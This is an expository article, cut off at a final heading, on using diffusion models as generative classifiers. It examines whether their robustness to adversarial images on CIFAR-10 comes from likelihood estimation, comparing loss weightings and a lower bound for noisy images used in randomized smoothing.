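# Diffusion models as likelihood estimators for classifying perturbed and adversarial images

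## Attacked images, generative classifiers and diffusion models

A diffusion classifier is an image classifier built from a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. If it also takes a class label as input, how well it removes the noise under each label is evidence of how probable the image is as a cat, a ship or a frog, and Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into a classification. The classifier needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model. It also seems harder than an ordinary classifier to fool with deliberately altered images. Its robustness depends partly on how accurate the probabilities are, and the usual calculation gives only a lower bound on them.

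### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) states the attacker's aim formally. Given a classifier g and an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for an altered image x_adv with g(x_adv) ≠ y or, in a targeted attack, g(x_adv) = t for a class t chosen in advance. Researchers usually assume the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The standard method is then projected gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, takes a small step that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the permitted distance from the original.

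CIFAR-10, the usual test set in this field, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ limit on an attack caps the change to any single number, usually at 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, usually at 0.5. The two limits allow different attacks. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker who changes only one number can move it by half the brightness range, far more than the ℓ∞ limit allows.

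Neither limit matches human perception very well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance, though the picture looks the same. Xiao and colleagues' StAdv attack exploits this by moving pixels instead of changing their colours. For each pixel of the altered image, it chooses a small displacement to the place in the original to copy from, interpolating between the four nearest pixels when that place falls between grid points. It searches for displacements that cause a misclassification while penalising neighbouring pixels that move differently, so the distortion stays smooth. Against two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded in 99.56% and 98.84% of cases. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the first paper to attack diffusion classifiers, used all three kinds of attack, with bounds of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5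 for ℓ2 and 0.05 for StAdv.

The benchmark *RobustBench* (2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so published figures are the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a specified attack. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower them.

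Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on the same quantity. At radius r, it is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation of length r or less changes the label. For diffusion classifiers, the relevant proof comes from randomized smoothing, in which the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. The larger the majority, the larger the safe radius. Because the vote is a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses the term approximate certified accuracy. Certified accuracy can be much lower than accuracy under attack, and *RobustBench* warns that certificates often understate robustness considerably, especially when training did not take certification into account.

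Testing a defence against a weak attack can make it look more robust than it is. Many early defences spoiled the gradients that attackers use to find adversarial images, but did not eliminate the images themselves. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore called for testing every proposed defence with an adaptive attack, which an adversary builds after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and no restriction except the agreed limits on the threat. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, even though each had been published with an attempt at adaptive evaluation. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence.

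*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that the *RobustBench* leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or on optimisation loops at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them and evaluating them fairly takes a lot of computation. A diffusion classifier draws fresh random noise for the images it labels, so the exclusion seems to apply to it. If so, its attack results lack the check that a shared leaderboard gives other methods.

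### Learning p(y|x) or learning p(x|y)

Most image classifiers are discriminative. They learn p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, directly from labelled examples. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given the label, and obtains the label by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_y′ p(x|y′) p(y′)

When all classes are equally common, the factor p(y) cancels, and the predicted label is the class under which the image is most probable.

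A model of what cats look like is much harder to learn than a boundary between cats and dogs, but the hope is that the extra knowledge helps with inputs unlike the training data. Training puts little constraint on a discriminative classifier's answers for such inputs. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, pointed to images that look like noise to a person and still receive a confident label. They argued that a model of the images within each class offers a way to check that an image labelled "bus" actually contains the features of a bus. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, connected this hope to what they call the off-manifold conjecture, that adversarial images lie far from the thin region of pixel space that real images occupy. If that is right, a good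 model should assign a low probability as a dog to a cat altered to pass for one. The conjecture is open to dispute, and they cite a synthetic counterexample by Gilmer and colleagues.

A toy problem helps show how strong this argument is. Suppose two equally common classes have "images" that are single numbers on a line. Clean values of the plus class come from N(+1, 0.5²), the normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 0.5, and clean values of the minus class come from N(−1, 0.5²). For a value x, the log of the odds in favour of the plus class is then exactly 8x. A value of 0.3 belongs to the plus class with odds of about 11 to 1. An attacker who moves it by 0.4, to −0.1, changes even a perfect classifier's answer, because −0.1 is more probable under the minus class.

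The point x = 3 lies four standard deviations from the nearer mean, where the density of the plus class is about one three-thousandth of its peak. Under a model of p(x|y), this low density indicates that the point is unusual. But that information cancels in Bayes' rule, which gives odds of e²⁴ to 1 for the plus class. A discriminative classifier that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would give the same odds as the generative one, here and at every other point on the line. Any advantage of a generative classifier must therefore come either from a separate use of p(x) or from making smaller errors than a discriminative network where data are scarce.

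Schott and colleagues addressed this difficulty by adding a small constant to the likelihood of every class, so that the predicted class probabilities become nearly equal when all the likelihoods are tiny. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma rejected inputs whose estimated p(x) fell below a threshold. Basic diffusion classifiers use neither method.

Both of these early studies, published in 2019, found encouraging results on simple images. Schott and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained a separate variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, and it also gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Because an attacker can fool the half of the network that does the compressing, they discarded that half at test time and searched for the best code by gradient descent, starting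 from the best of 8,000 random guesses. The resulting classifier resisted many kinds of attack, including one they designed specifically against it, better than any earlier MNIST classifier, though they acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also reported that generative classifiers were more robust than comparable discriminative networks, on MNIST and on a reduced CIFAR-10 with only airplanes and frogs. They used two classes because, on all ten, the fully generative models they tried labelled fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly, so attacking them would have shown little about robustness.

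### How a diffusion model works

Diffusion models supplied the missing accuracy. Such a model has a forward process, which is fixed and adds noise, and a reverse process, which it learns and which removes noise. The notation here follows Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. Starting from a clean image x_0, the forward process produces at step t

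x_t = x_0 + σ_t ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I),

where ε is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each number in the image. The noise level σ_t grows with t until, at the last step T, the noise swamps the picture. Many papers also shrink the image as they add noise, writing x_t = √α_t x_0 + σ_t ε. Dividing through by √α_t gives the form above with noise level σ_t/√α_t, so the difference is one of bookkeeping.

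The network is a denoiser h(x_t, σ_t, y) that takes a noisy image x_t, the noise level σ_t and, optionally, a class y, and returns an estimate of the clean image x_0. Training adds noise at a random level to a clean image and adjusts the network to reduce the squared distance ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x_0‖². Some networks predict the noise ε instead. Subtracting σ_t times the predicted noise from x_t then gives an estimate of the clean image, and the squared error in this estimate is σ_t² times the squared error in the noise.

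No denoiser can recover the clean image exactly, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. The best it can do is return their average, weighted by how probable each is. Chen and colleagues derive this ideal output for a finite set of images, in terms of predicted noise. Restated for the denoiser, it is a weighted average of the images in class y, where image x⁽ⁱ⁾ has a weight proportional to exp(−‖x_t − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖²/2σ_t²). The nearest image dominates when there is little noise. As the noise increases, the weights become nearly equal and the output approaches the blurry mean of the class.

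For the two classes on the line the ideal denoiser has a closed form. If a class has mean μ and spread s, then

h(x, σ, y) = (s²x + σ²μ) / (s² + σ²),

with s = 0.5 and μ = +1 or −1. The formula strikes a compromise between the noisy value x and the class mean μ. At σ = 0 it returns x untouched, and as σ grows it moves towards μ. Adding noise also widens each class without moving its centre: at noise level σ the values of the plus class follow N(+1, 0.25 + σ²).

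To generate a picture, the reverse process starts from pure noise, x_T drawn from N(0, σ_T² I), and works back one step at a time. If x_0 were known, the distribution of x_{t−1} given x_t would be an exact Gaussian. The model puts the denoiser's estimate in place of x_0 and draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with

mean = [(σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²) h(x_t, σ_t, y) + σ_{t−1}² x_t] / σ_t²

variance = σ_{t−1}² (σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²) / σ_t².

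(The certification paper prints the variance with its indices one step later; this version matches the mean.) Each step moves the noisy image part of the way towards the estimated clean one and then adds a little fresh noise. Suppose the current value in the plus class is 1.4 at noise level 1, and the next level down is 0.5. The denoiser returns 1.08. The next value then has mean 0.75 × 1.08 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 1.16 and standard deviation 0.43.

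The chain also assigns a probability to any given clean image. One multiplies the probabilities of all the steps along a path from pure noise to x_0, and adds up the result over every possible path:

p(x_0|y) = ∫ p(x_T) ∏ p(x_{t−1}|x_t, y) dx_1 … dx_T

where the product runs over the steps from T down to 1. For real images nobody can evaluate this integral, and the lower bound takes its place.

### From generator to classifier

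Diffusion models can also be used to calculate a likelihood directly, without the bound. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) calculates log p(x|y) using a continuous-time diffusion model and a deterministic version of the process, which follows a single path from image to noise. The classifier reached 95.04% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, against 95.42% for a comparable discriminative network, and its likelihoods were competitive with those of good generative models. Earlier work had suggested that a model could not have both high accuracy and good likelihoods.

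They then attacked it, using only 216 images because a single forward and backward pass through the calculation took about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics card. The attack succeeded on every image, under both the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, even though the model had high accuracy and respectable likelihoods on clean images. They could rule out one explanation, because this model, unlike some earlier generative models, did not give blends of two photographs a higher likelihood than either photograph. They could only conjecture about the cause, suggesting for example that a robust generative classifier may need a latent space, the space of its internal codes, with far fewer dimensions than the image.

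Three groups then proposed, at about the same time, using the denoising error as the class score. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method adds noise to the image, denoises it once for each candidate class, and picks the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) named the method Diffusion Classifier in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. They applied it to Stable Diffusion, using text prompts as classes, and to a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, where it reached 79.1% accuracy.

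Li and colleagues' robustness result concerns unaltered photographs, and they left attacks to future work. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural pictures that the discriminative network ResNet-50 gets wrong, the Diffusion Classifier scored 30.2%, while the best of seven discriminative networks trained on the same data scored 20.8%. The advantage did not carry over to two other shifted test sets. Li and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A may favour their method because it makes different mistakes from ResNet-50, which was used to select the pictures.

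Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, applied much the same idea to Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. They called the denoising score a proxy for the likelihood, since a diffusion model does not produce exact likelihoods. Their most striking test used pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. Imagen made fewer than half as many errors on these as CLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to text. This is evidence that Imagen, like people, relies on shape, but the test did not involve an adversary either.

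Only Chen and colleagues, in the single-model paper, studied what an attacker could do. They found the Diffusion Classifier much harder to break than earlier generative classifiers on CIFAR-10. They then strengthened it into the Robust Diffusion Classifier, which slightly adjusts the input to raise its estimated likelihood before classifying it.

In the example of two classes on a line, a clean value of 0.5 belongs to the plus class with odds of about 55 to 1. Suppose the noise level is 0.5. If the draw is ε = 0.2, the noisy value is 0.6. The plus denoiser returns 0.8 and the minus denoiser returns −0.2, so they miss the original by 0.3 and 0.7, and the classifier correctly picks the plus class. If the draw is ε = 1.2, the noisy value is 1.1, the denoisers return 1.05 and 0.05, and they miss by 0.55 and 0.45. The classifier then wrongly picks the minus class, even though both denoisers are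 perfect. This happens whenever the draw is above 1, which is about one draw in six. Over all draws, the average squared error is 0.125 for the plus class and 0.625 for the minus class, so a classifier that averages over enough draws classifies this value correctly.

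## Is the class score really a likelihood?

The last example used a single noise level. A working Diffusion Classifier adds up the denoising errors at many levels, so its designer has to choose a weight for each level. The total gives a lower bound on log p(x_0|y) only if the weights are the ones derived for that bound. Chen and colleagues describe the total as an estimate of the likelihood, but their most accurate classifier uses different weights.

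### The weight that the bound prescribes

Writing q for the forward process, one can turn the integral over all paths from noise to image into an average over the noisy versions of x_0 that q produces:

log p(x_0|y) = log E_q[ p(x_0, …, x_T|y) / q(x_1, …, x_T|x_0) ]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside the average gives a lower bound. This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. After some rearrangement it is a constant minus one term for each step of the chain. Each term measures how far the model's Gaussian distribution for x_{t−1} lies from the one that would hold if x_0 were known. Their variances are equal, so the term depends only on the distance between their means and comes to

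½ (1/σ_{t−1}² − 1/σ_t²) ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x_0‖²

The factor in front of the squared error is the loss weight. For closely spaced noise levels, it is almost exactly (σ_t − σ_{t−1})/σ_t³, which matches the form in Chen and colleagues' certification paper apart from a shift of index. They treat the rest of the bound as a constant and leave it out of the class score.

For the two classes on a line, with perfect denoisers, a class with mean μ and spread s has an average squared error at noise level σ of

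[σ⁴(x − μ)² + s⁴σ²] / (s² + σ²)²

When both classes have the same spread, the error under the minus class exceeds the error under the plus class by 4xσ⁴/(s² + σ²)². For positive x, this difference is positive at every noise level, so any positive weight gives the right label once the classifier has averaged over enough noise. The bound's weight, 1/σ³, also gives the right probability, because multiplying the difference by it and integrating over all noise levels gives 2x/s², or 8x, which is exactly the log odds.

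Unequal spreads remove this protection. Suppose the plus class narrows to a spread of 0.25 while the minus class keeps its 0.5. The value 0.2 is nearer to the plus mean, but it lies 3.2 standard deviations from that mean and only 2.4 from the minus mean. The odds are 4.7 to 1 that it belongs to the minus class. At noise level 0.25, the average errors are 0.18 for the plus class and 0.10 for the minus class, so the minus class correctly has the lower error. At noise level 1, they are 0.57 and 0.96, which wrongly favors the plus class. The bound's weight still recovers the correct odds, but a uniform weight on all levels from 0 to 2 picks the plus class, however many noise draws are averaged.

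Classes of real photographs are unlikely to have equal spreads in every direction, so on paper the bound's weight is the safe one.

The formula in the certification paper also departs from Bayes' rule by dividing the weighted sum by the number of values in the image times the number of steps. For a CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 steps, that divisor is about three million. The division preserves the ranking of the classes but shrinks even a very large difference in log-likelihood to almost nothing. The resulting class "probabilities" are nearly equal, so they can be used as scores but not as measures of confidence.

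### Six weights on one model

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compared six loss weights on the same 512 CIFAR-10 test images and the same diffusion model, EDM, an off-the-shelf network by Karras and colleagues. In the table, σ_d is a constant representing the typical spread of pixel values, set to 0.5 in EDM.

| Weight on the squared error | Label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_t³, from the bound | ELBO | 44.53% |
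| 1 at every level | Uniform | 85.76% |
| (σ_t² + σ_d²)/(σ_t² σ_d²) | EDM-W | 88.67% |
| 1/σ_t | DDPM | 90.23% |
| A bell curve in log σ_t | EDM-p(t) | 93.75% |
| EDM-W times the bell curve | EDM (training weight) | 94.92% |

The two best weights differ by six images out of 512, which could be chance, but the bound's weight trails all the others by too much for chance to explain. Chen and colleagues called this result surprising, and they found that the weight derived from the corresponding bound for noisy inputs also did worst. They compared only clean accuracy, so their results don't show how each weight would perform under attack.

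Their explanation is that a classifier should use the weight its model was trained with, and that accuracy improves as the two get closer. The table supports this only loosely, because EDM-W, one of the two factors of the training weight, scored slightly below 1/σ_t, which is not a factor. Another possible explanation is that the bell curve emphasises middle noise levels, where classes may be easiest to tell apart regardless of how the model was trained. Separating the two explanations would take more than one model. A second model would have to be trained with a different weight, and both models tested under both weights.

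### What may go wrong at low noise

The bound's weight is heavily concentrated at the lowest noise levels. On an evenly spaced grid that starts one step above zero, the weights are in the proportions 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on, so the lowest level carries 83% of the total. That figure somewhat overstates the level's influence, because the denoising error also shrinks with the noise, roughly in proportion to σ². The bound still gives faint noise far more influence than any other weight in the table does.

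Chen and colleagues did not test why this ruins the classifier, so any explanation is an inference. One possibility is that chance decides the result at low noise. Removing a little noise from a photograph hardly depends on whether it shows a cat or a ship, so the denoisers for different classes make almost the same error, and the random noise draw determines which error is smaller. The line example, with equal spreads of 0.5, shows how strong this effect can be. For a clean value of 0.5, a single draw favours the wrong class about 2% of the time at noise level 1, but 46% of the time at noise level 0.05, which is close to chance.

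The bound's weight then magnifies these near-random comparisons. With one draw at each of twenty noise levels, from 0.1 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and weights of 1/σ³, the sum favours the wrong class about once in 21 attempts. With equal weights, it almost never does. Both denoisers are perfect here and the bound's weight is theoretically correct, but it needs many more draws to give reliable results.

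Another possibility is that the network is less accurate at very faint noise, because EDM's training gave little importance to it, and that the bound's weight amplifies those errors. More draws would fix the first problem but not this one. Chen and colleagues found in the single-model paper that extra draws per level improved neither accuracy nor robustness. That does not settle the matter, though, because their classifier reached 93.55% clean accuracy and so is very unlikely to have used the bound's weight.

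That earlier paper also analysed a classifier whose weight falls steadily as the noise level rises, and called this reasonable on the ground that very noisy examples matter little for classification. The later comparison suggests otherwise, at least for a real network, because moving weight away from the faintest noise raised accuracy by more than forty percentage points.

### Weighted losses as mixtures of bounds

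The class score can still be related to likelihood even if the best weight differs from the one in the likelihood bound. The main argument for this comes from *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023), which shows that a reweighted loss can be made of likelihood bounds for noisy versions of the image rather than the original image. The paper studies the training losses of diffusion models, not classifiers, but its result applies to any weighted sum of denoising errors.

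A chain with three noise levels is enough to show how this works. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the average errors at low, middle and high noise, each already multiplied by the bound's own weight. The sum e₁ + e₂ + e₃ gives the bound for the clean image. Leave out the first term, and e₂ + e₃ gives the average bound for the image after it has received the lowest level of noise. On its own, e₃ does the same for the middle level. In each case there is also a constant that is the same for every class. Now suppose somebody doubles the middle term and quadruples the last:

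e₁ + 2e₂ + 4e₃ = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) + (e₂ + e₃) + 2e₃

The reweighted sum combines three bounds with weights 1, 1 and 2. If the multipliers on e₁, e₂ and e₃ are 1, 2 and 1 instead, the sum becomes (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) + (e₂ + e₃) − e₃. The last bound is now subtracted, and the difference between two lower bounds is not generally a lower bound.

Kingma and Gao use integration by parts to prove this for a continuous range of noise levels, provided that the multiplier (the chosen weight divided by the bound's weight) never falls as the noise rises. They call such a weighting monotonic. The score is then a lower bound on the average log-likelihood of noised copies of the image, where each noise level's share of the average depends on how steeply the multiplier rises at that level.

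EDM's training weight does not meet the condition, and Kingma and Gao list it as non-monotonic. In terms of the noise level, the multiplier they give is proportional to

(σ² + 0.25) exp(−(ln σ + 1.2)² / 2.88)

This rises up to a noise level of about 5.2, roughly ten times the spread of the pixel values, and falls from there on. (Chen and colleagues' printed version, applied at evenly spaced noise levels, has its peak at about 23 instead, because EDM's training draws the logarithm of the noise level. The condition fails either way.)

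It is hard to say how much the violation matters for classification. In the line example with equal spreads, noise levels above 5.2 contribute less than 1% of the log odds, so a wrong sign there would do no harm. But a photograph has 3,072 values, and a broad patch of blue sky stays detectable under much heavier noise than any single number does, so a wrong sign at those levels may do harm when classifying photographs.

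At noise level 0.01, where the image is practically clean, the multiplier is 0.3% of its peak, so the bound on the clean image's own likelihood has almost no weight in the mixture that makes up the score. Such a small weight is typical. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024), which rederives Kingma and Gao's result and discusses an extension to non-monotonic weights, notes that the weight at the lowest noise level is very small by construction. Almost three quarters of the multiplier's rise occurs above noise level 0.5, where the noise is as large as the spread of the pixel values. To the extent that the Diffusion Classifier estimates likelihoods, they are therefore those of heavily noised copies of the image.

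The condition also does not predict which weights classify well. Chen and colleagues' first four weights satisfy it, whether the noise levels are spaced evenly or evenly on a logarithmic scale, and their accuracy ranged from 44.53% to 90.23%. The two weights that include the bell curve break it and reached 93.75% and 94.92%. With only six weights and one model, these results give no reason to think that breaking the condition helps. But although Kingma and Gao's theorem gives some weighted scores a respectable interpretation, it cannot explain the accuracy of the best one.

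A classifier could use its model's training weight and still have a score made only of bounds if that weight were monotonic. Kingma and Gao built a monotonic version of EDM's weight by holding the multiplier constant above its peak, then trained a model with it on small ImageNet images. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and is better when lower. The monotonic and original weights both gave an FID of 1.43, so image quality does not seem to depend on the part of EDM's weight that breaks the monotonicity condition. Chen and colleagues' comparison did not include a classifier built on a model trained with a monotonic weight.

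### Integrating the likelihood instead of bounding it

If these classifiers resist attacks because they estimate likelihoods, then a classifier with a better likelihood calculation should resist attacks at least as well. The score-based generative classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues is the natural test, because it does without the bound. Its method comes from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), and obtains the likelihood by a change of variables along the deterministic path x(t), which runs from the picture at time 0 to noise at time T:

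log p_0(x(0)) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f(x(t), t) dt

Here f is the velocity along the path, which the network supplies. The divergence ∇·f measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart or crowd together. Where paths spread out on the way to the noise, the images they started from were densely packed, so the integral raises the likelihood. Apart from numerical error, the result is the exact log-likelihood under the density that the deterministic process defines. Zimmermann and colleagues gave the network the class label as an input, ran the calculation once for each of the ten classes and chose the class with the largest value.

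In the single-model paper's comparison, the integrated classifier has 0% robust accuracy under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, while the Diffusion Classifier has 35.94% and 76.95%, respectively. Some of the integrated classifier's figures probably come from Zimmermann and colleagues' paper, since the clean accuracy of 95.04% is the same in both papers and does not correspond to a whole number of images out of 512. This does not weaken the 0% result, which matches what Zimmermann and colleagues found.

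So the method with the more exact likelihood fails completely, which is the strongest evidence against explaining the robustness by likelihood alone. But this is not a controlled experiment, because the two classifiers have different networks, noise processes and training losses. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs with an objective meant to maximise the likelihood, whereas EDM's training loss puts more weight on middle noise levels. Any of these differences could contribute to the result.

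The integrated calculation starts from the attacked image itself and follows one path, with no random noise to cover the attacker's changes, whereas the Diffusion Classifier uses only noisy versions of the image, many of them heavily noised. In the certification paper, Chen and colleagues say that noise at the higher levels significantly masks adversarial perturbations. A simple calculation supports this. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5 shifts the noisy image by one standard deviation of the noise at level 0.5, but by only a tenth of one at level 5. A full-strength ℓ∞ attack is 3.5 times as long, so its shift is 3.5 times as large relative to the same noise. This may be part of the reason why the Diffusion Classifier does so much worse under the ℓ∞ limit. If the masking account is right, the classifier's robustness comes largely from averaging over noise, and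 its link with likelihood is less important.

The integrated classifier's likelihoods also gave it no visible advantage on ordinary image corruptions other than noise. On a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions, Zimmermann and colleagues measured 76.24% accuracy for the classifier, against 74.42% for a comparable discriminative network. When they left out the noise corruptions, the classifier scored 75.71% and the discriminative network 80.21%. Training as a denoiser had made the classifier good at handling noise.

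Chen and colleagues argue for the opposite view. They built a classifier from the ideal denoiser for a finite set of images, and it kept 100% robust accuracy when attacked under both limits. On the same kind of attack, their trained network had a much larger denoising loss than the ideal denoiser. They concluded that accurate density estimation does make a classifier robust, and that the trained model falls short because its density is inaccurate or because its bound gap, the difference between the log-likelihood and its lower bound, is large.

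The 100% figure is weak evidence of how well a model would classify pictures it was not trained on. This ideal denoiser minimises the loss over the training and test sets together, so it is fitted to the clean original of every attacked picture. An attacked picture stays very close to its original, so the classifier only has to find the nearest match. The experiment shows that pictures of different classes are further apart than the attack can move a picture.

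The classifier can work even if the bound gap does not vanish. To turn the denoising losses into class probabilities, Chen and colleagues assume that the gap approaches zero for every class, but in their proof it enters as a separate factor for each class. Equal factors cancel in Bayes' rule, so only differences in the gap between classes can change the classification. The integrated classifier has no such gap and still has no defence against attacks, which suggests that the inaccurate density is the more serious fault. The gap may do additional harm in the Diffusion Classifier, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

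### Likelihood and recognisable content

Even a very accurate likelihood depends little on what a picture shows. Researchers usually report the likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits that a model needs to encode one of the image's values. Zimmermann and colleagues' model needs 3.11, or about 9,550 bits for a whole CIFAR-10 picture, while naming one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits. A deeper network lowered the figure to 3.08, which saves 92 bits per picture, almost thirty times the number needed for the label, but classification accuracy did not change. A model can evidently get much better at predicting grain, texture and small variations in colour without learning more about the objects in the pictures.

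Work on image generation suggests the same thing. Kingma and Gao note that the losses that produce the best-looking images are not the ones that maximise the likelihood bound. Practitioners moved weight away from the lowest noise levels because doing so improved the images. A classifier that uses such a weighting probably benefits too, since heavier noise destroys fine texture but leaves the outlines and large areas of colour that people use to recognise things. If so, the training weighting is better for classification because it approximates the clean image's likelihood less well, though none of the experiments described here test this directly.

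An attacker can also change the likelihood itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) examined GLOW and RealNVP, two image models that compute exact likelihoods through a series of invertible steps. Small adversarial changes to the input distorted both models' likelihood scores, and the paper expresses serious doubts about relying on such scores. Adding attacked images to the training data made the scores more stable and kept the likelihood of clean test images high. High likelihoods on clean images therefore don't show how far an attacker could shift the score.

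## The lower bound for an image that already contains noise

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies x_τ = x_0 + σ_τ ε, so its base classifier must label x_τ rather than the clean image x_0. The defender chooses the noise level σ_τ in advance, and τ is the step of the forward process at which the noise reaches that level. A generative classifier therefore needs p(x_τ|y), the density of noisy images of class y.

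Ordinary classifiers handle noisy images badly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the poor performance of many smoothed classifiers to this weakness. One remedy is to train a new classifier on noisy images. Another is denoised smoothing, in which a denoiser cleans the noisy copy and an ordinary classifier labels the result. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this method. Chen and colleagues object that the first remedy doesn't help with a model that is already trained, and that the quality of the final classifier limits the second. They instead derived a lower bound on log p(x_τ|y) that needs only the diffusion model. This bound is the basis of the Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC).

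### What goes wrong with the clean-image score

Running the Diffusion Classifier on x_τ as if it were clean would cause two errors. The classifier would add noise of level σ_t and pass σ_t to the denoiser, although the resulting image would contain noise of level √(σ_t² + σ_τ²). Each noise level has its own ideal denoiser, as *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) points out, so the network would be denoising for the wrong level. The classifier would also compare the denoiser's output with x_τ, which still contains noise that a good denoiser removes.

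Even a perfect likelihood for clean images would give wrong answers for noisy ones, because the right label depends on how much noise the image contains. In the line example with unequal spreads (0.25 for the plus class and 0.5 for the minus class), a clean value of 0.2 belonged to the minus class. If 0.2 is instead a noisy value with σ_τ = 0.5, the noise has widened the plus class to a spread of 0.56 and the minus class to 0.71, and the odds are 1.9 to 1 in favour of plus.

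Kingma and Gao's bounds for noisy images cannot be used directly here because they apply to the average log-likelihood over noisy copies of a known clean image. The proof behind smoothing requires the base classifier to work from only one noisy copy, without the clean image.

### Conditioning on the noisy image

The derivation follows the one for clean images, except that the paths start at x_τ:

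log p(x_τ|y) = log E_q[ p(x_τ, …, x_T|y) / q(x_{τ+1}, …, x_T|x_τ) ]

Moving the logarithm inside the average again gives a lower bound, which separates into

log p(x_τ|y) ≥ E_q[log p(x_τ|x_{τ+1}, y)] − Σ E_q[ KL( q(x_{t−1}|x_t, x_τ) ‖ p(x_{t−1}|x_t, y) ) ] − KL( q(x_T|x_τ) ‖ p(x_T) )

with the sum running over t from τ + 2 to T. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The last term does not involve the class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes.

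The bound skips every noise level below σ_τ, and x_τ takes the place of x_0 in the posterior, the distribution of x_{t−1} given the images on either side of it. This posterior is easy to find because the forward process adds noise in independent portions. Going from σ_τ to σ_t adds a variance of σ_t² − σ_τ², whatever the clean image was. Given x_τ at one end and x_t at the other, x_{t−1} is therefore Gaussian with

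mean = [(σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²) x_τ + (σ_{t−1}² − σ_τ²) x_t] / (σ_t² − σ_τ²)

variance = (σ_{t−1}² − σ_τ²)(σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²) / (σ_t² − σ_τ²).

The model's own distribution for x_{t−1} has the same mean as before, [(σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²) h(x_t, σ_t, y) + σ_{t−1}² x_t] / σ_t². Chen and colleagues multiply the squared distance between the two means by one over twice the posterior's variance:

w_t^(τ) = (σ_t² − σ_τ²) / [2 (σ_{t−1}² − σ_τ²)(σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²)]

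(Their step numbers are one lower.) With σ_τ = 0, the posterior mean becomes [(σ_t² − σ_{t−1}²) x_0 + σ_{t−1}² x_t] / σ_t². The x_t terms in the two means then cancel, and the weighted term reduces to ½ (1/σ_{t−1}² − 1/σ_t²) ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x_0‖², which is the term in the clean-image bound.

To classify x_τ, EPNDC adds further noise to reach each higher level, computes the two means for every class, and adds up the weighted squared distances. The class with the smallest total wins. (The printed algorithm leaves out the minus sign in front of the sum. Anyone who follows it literally will select the least probable class.)

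The sum in the published theorem includes a term for the step from τ + 1 down to τ, where the posterior's variance is zero and the weight is infinite. The proof avoids this by starting the sum one step later and moving the remaining piece, E_q[log p(x_τ|x_{τ+1}, y)], into the constant. This piece is not strictly constant because it depends on y. However, its class-dependent part shrinks roughly in proportion to σ_{τ+1}² − σ_τ², so ignoring it causes little error if the first step is small.

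### Each term as a difference between two scores

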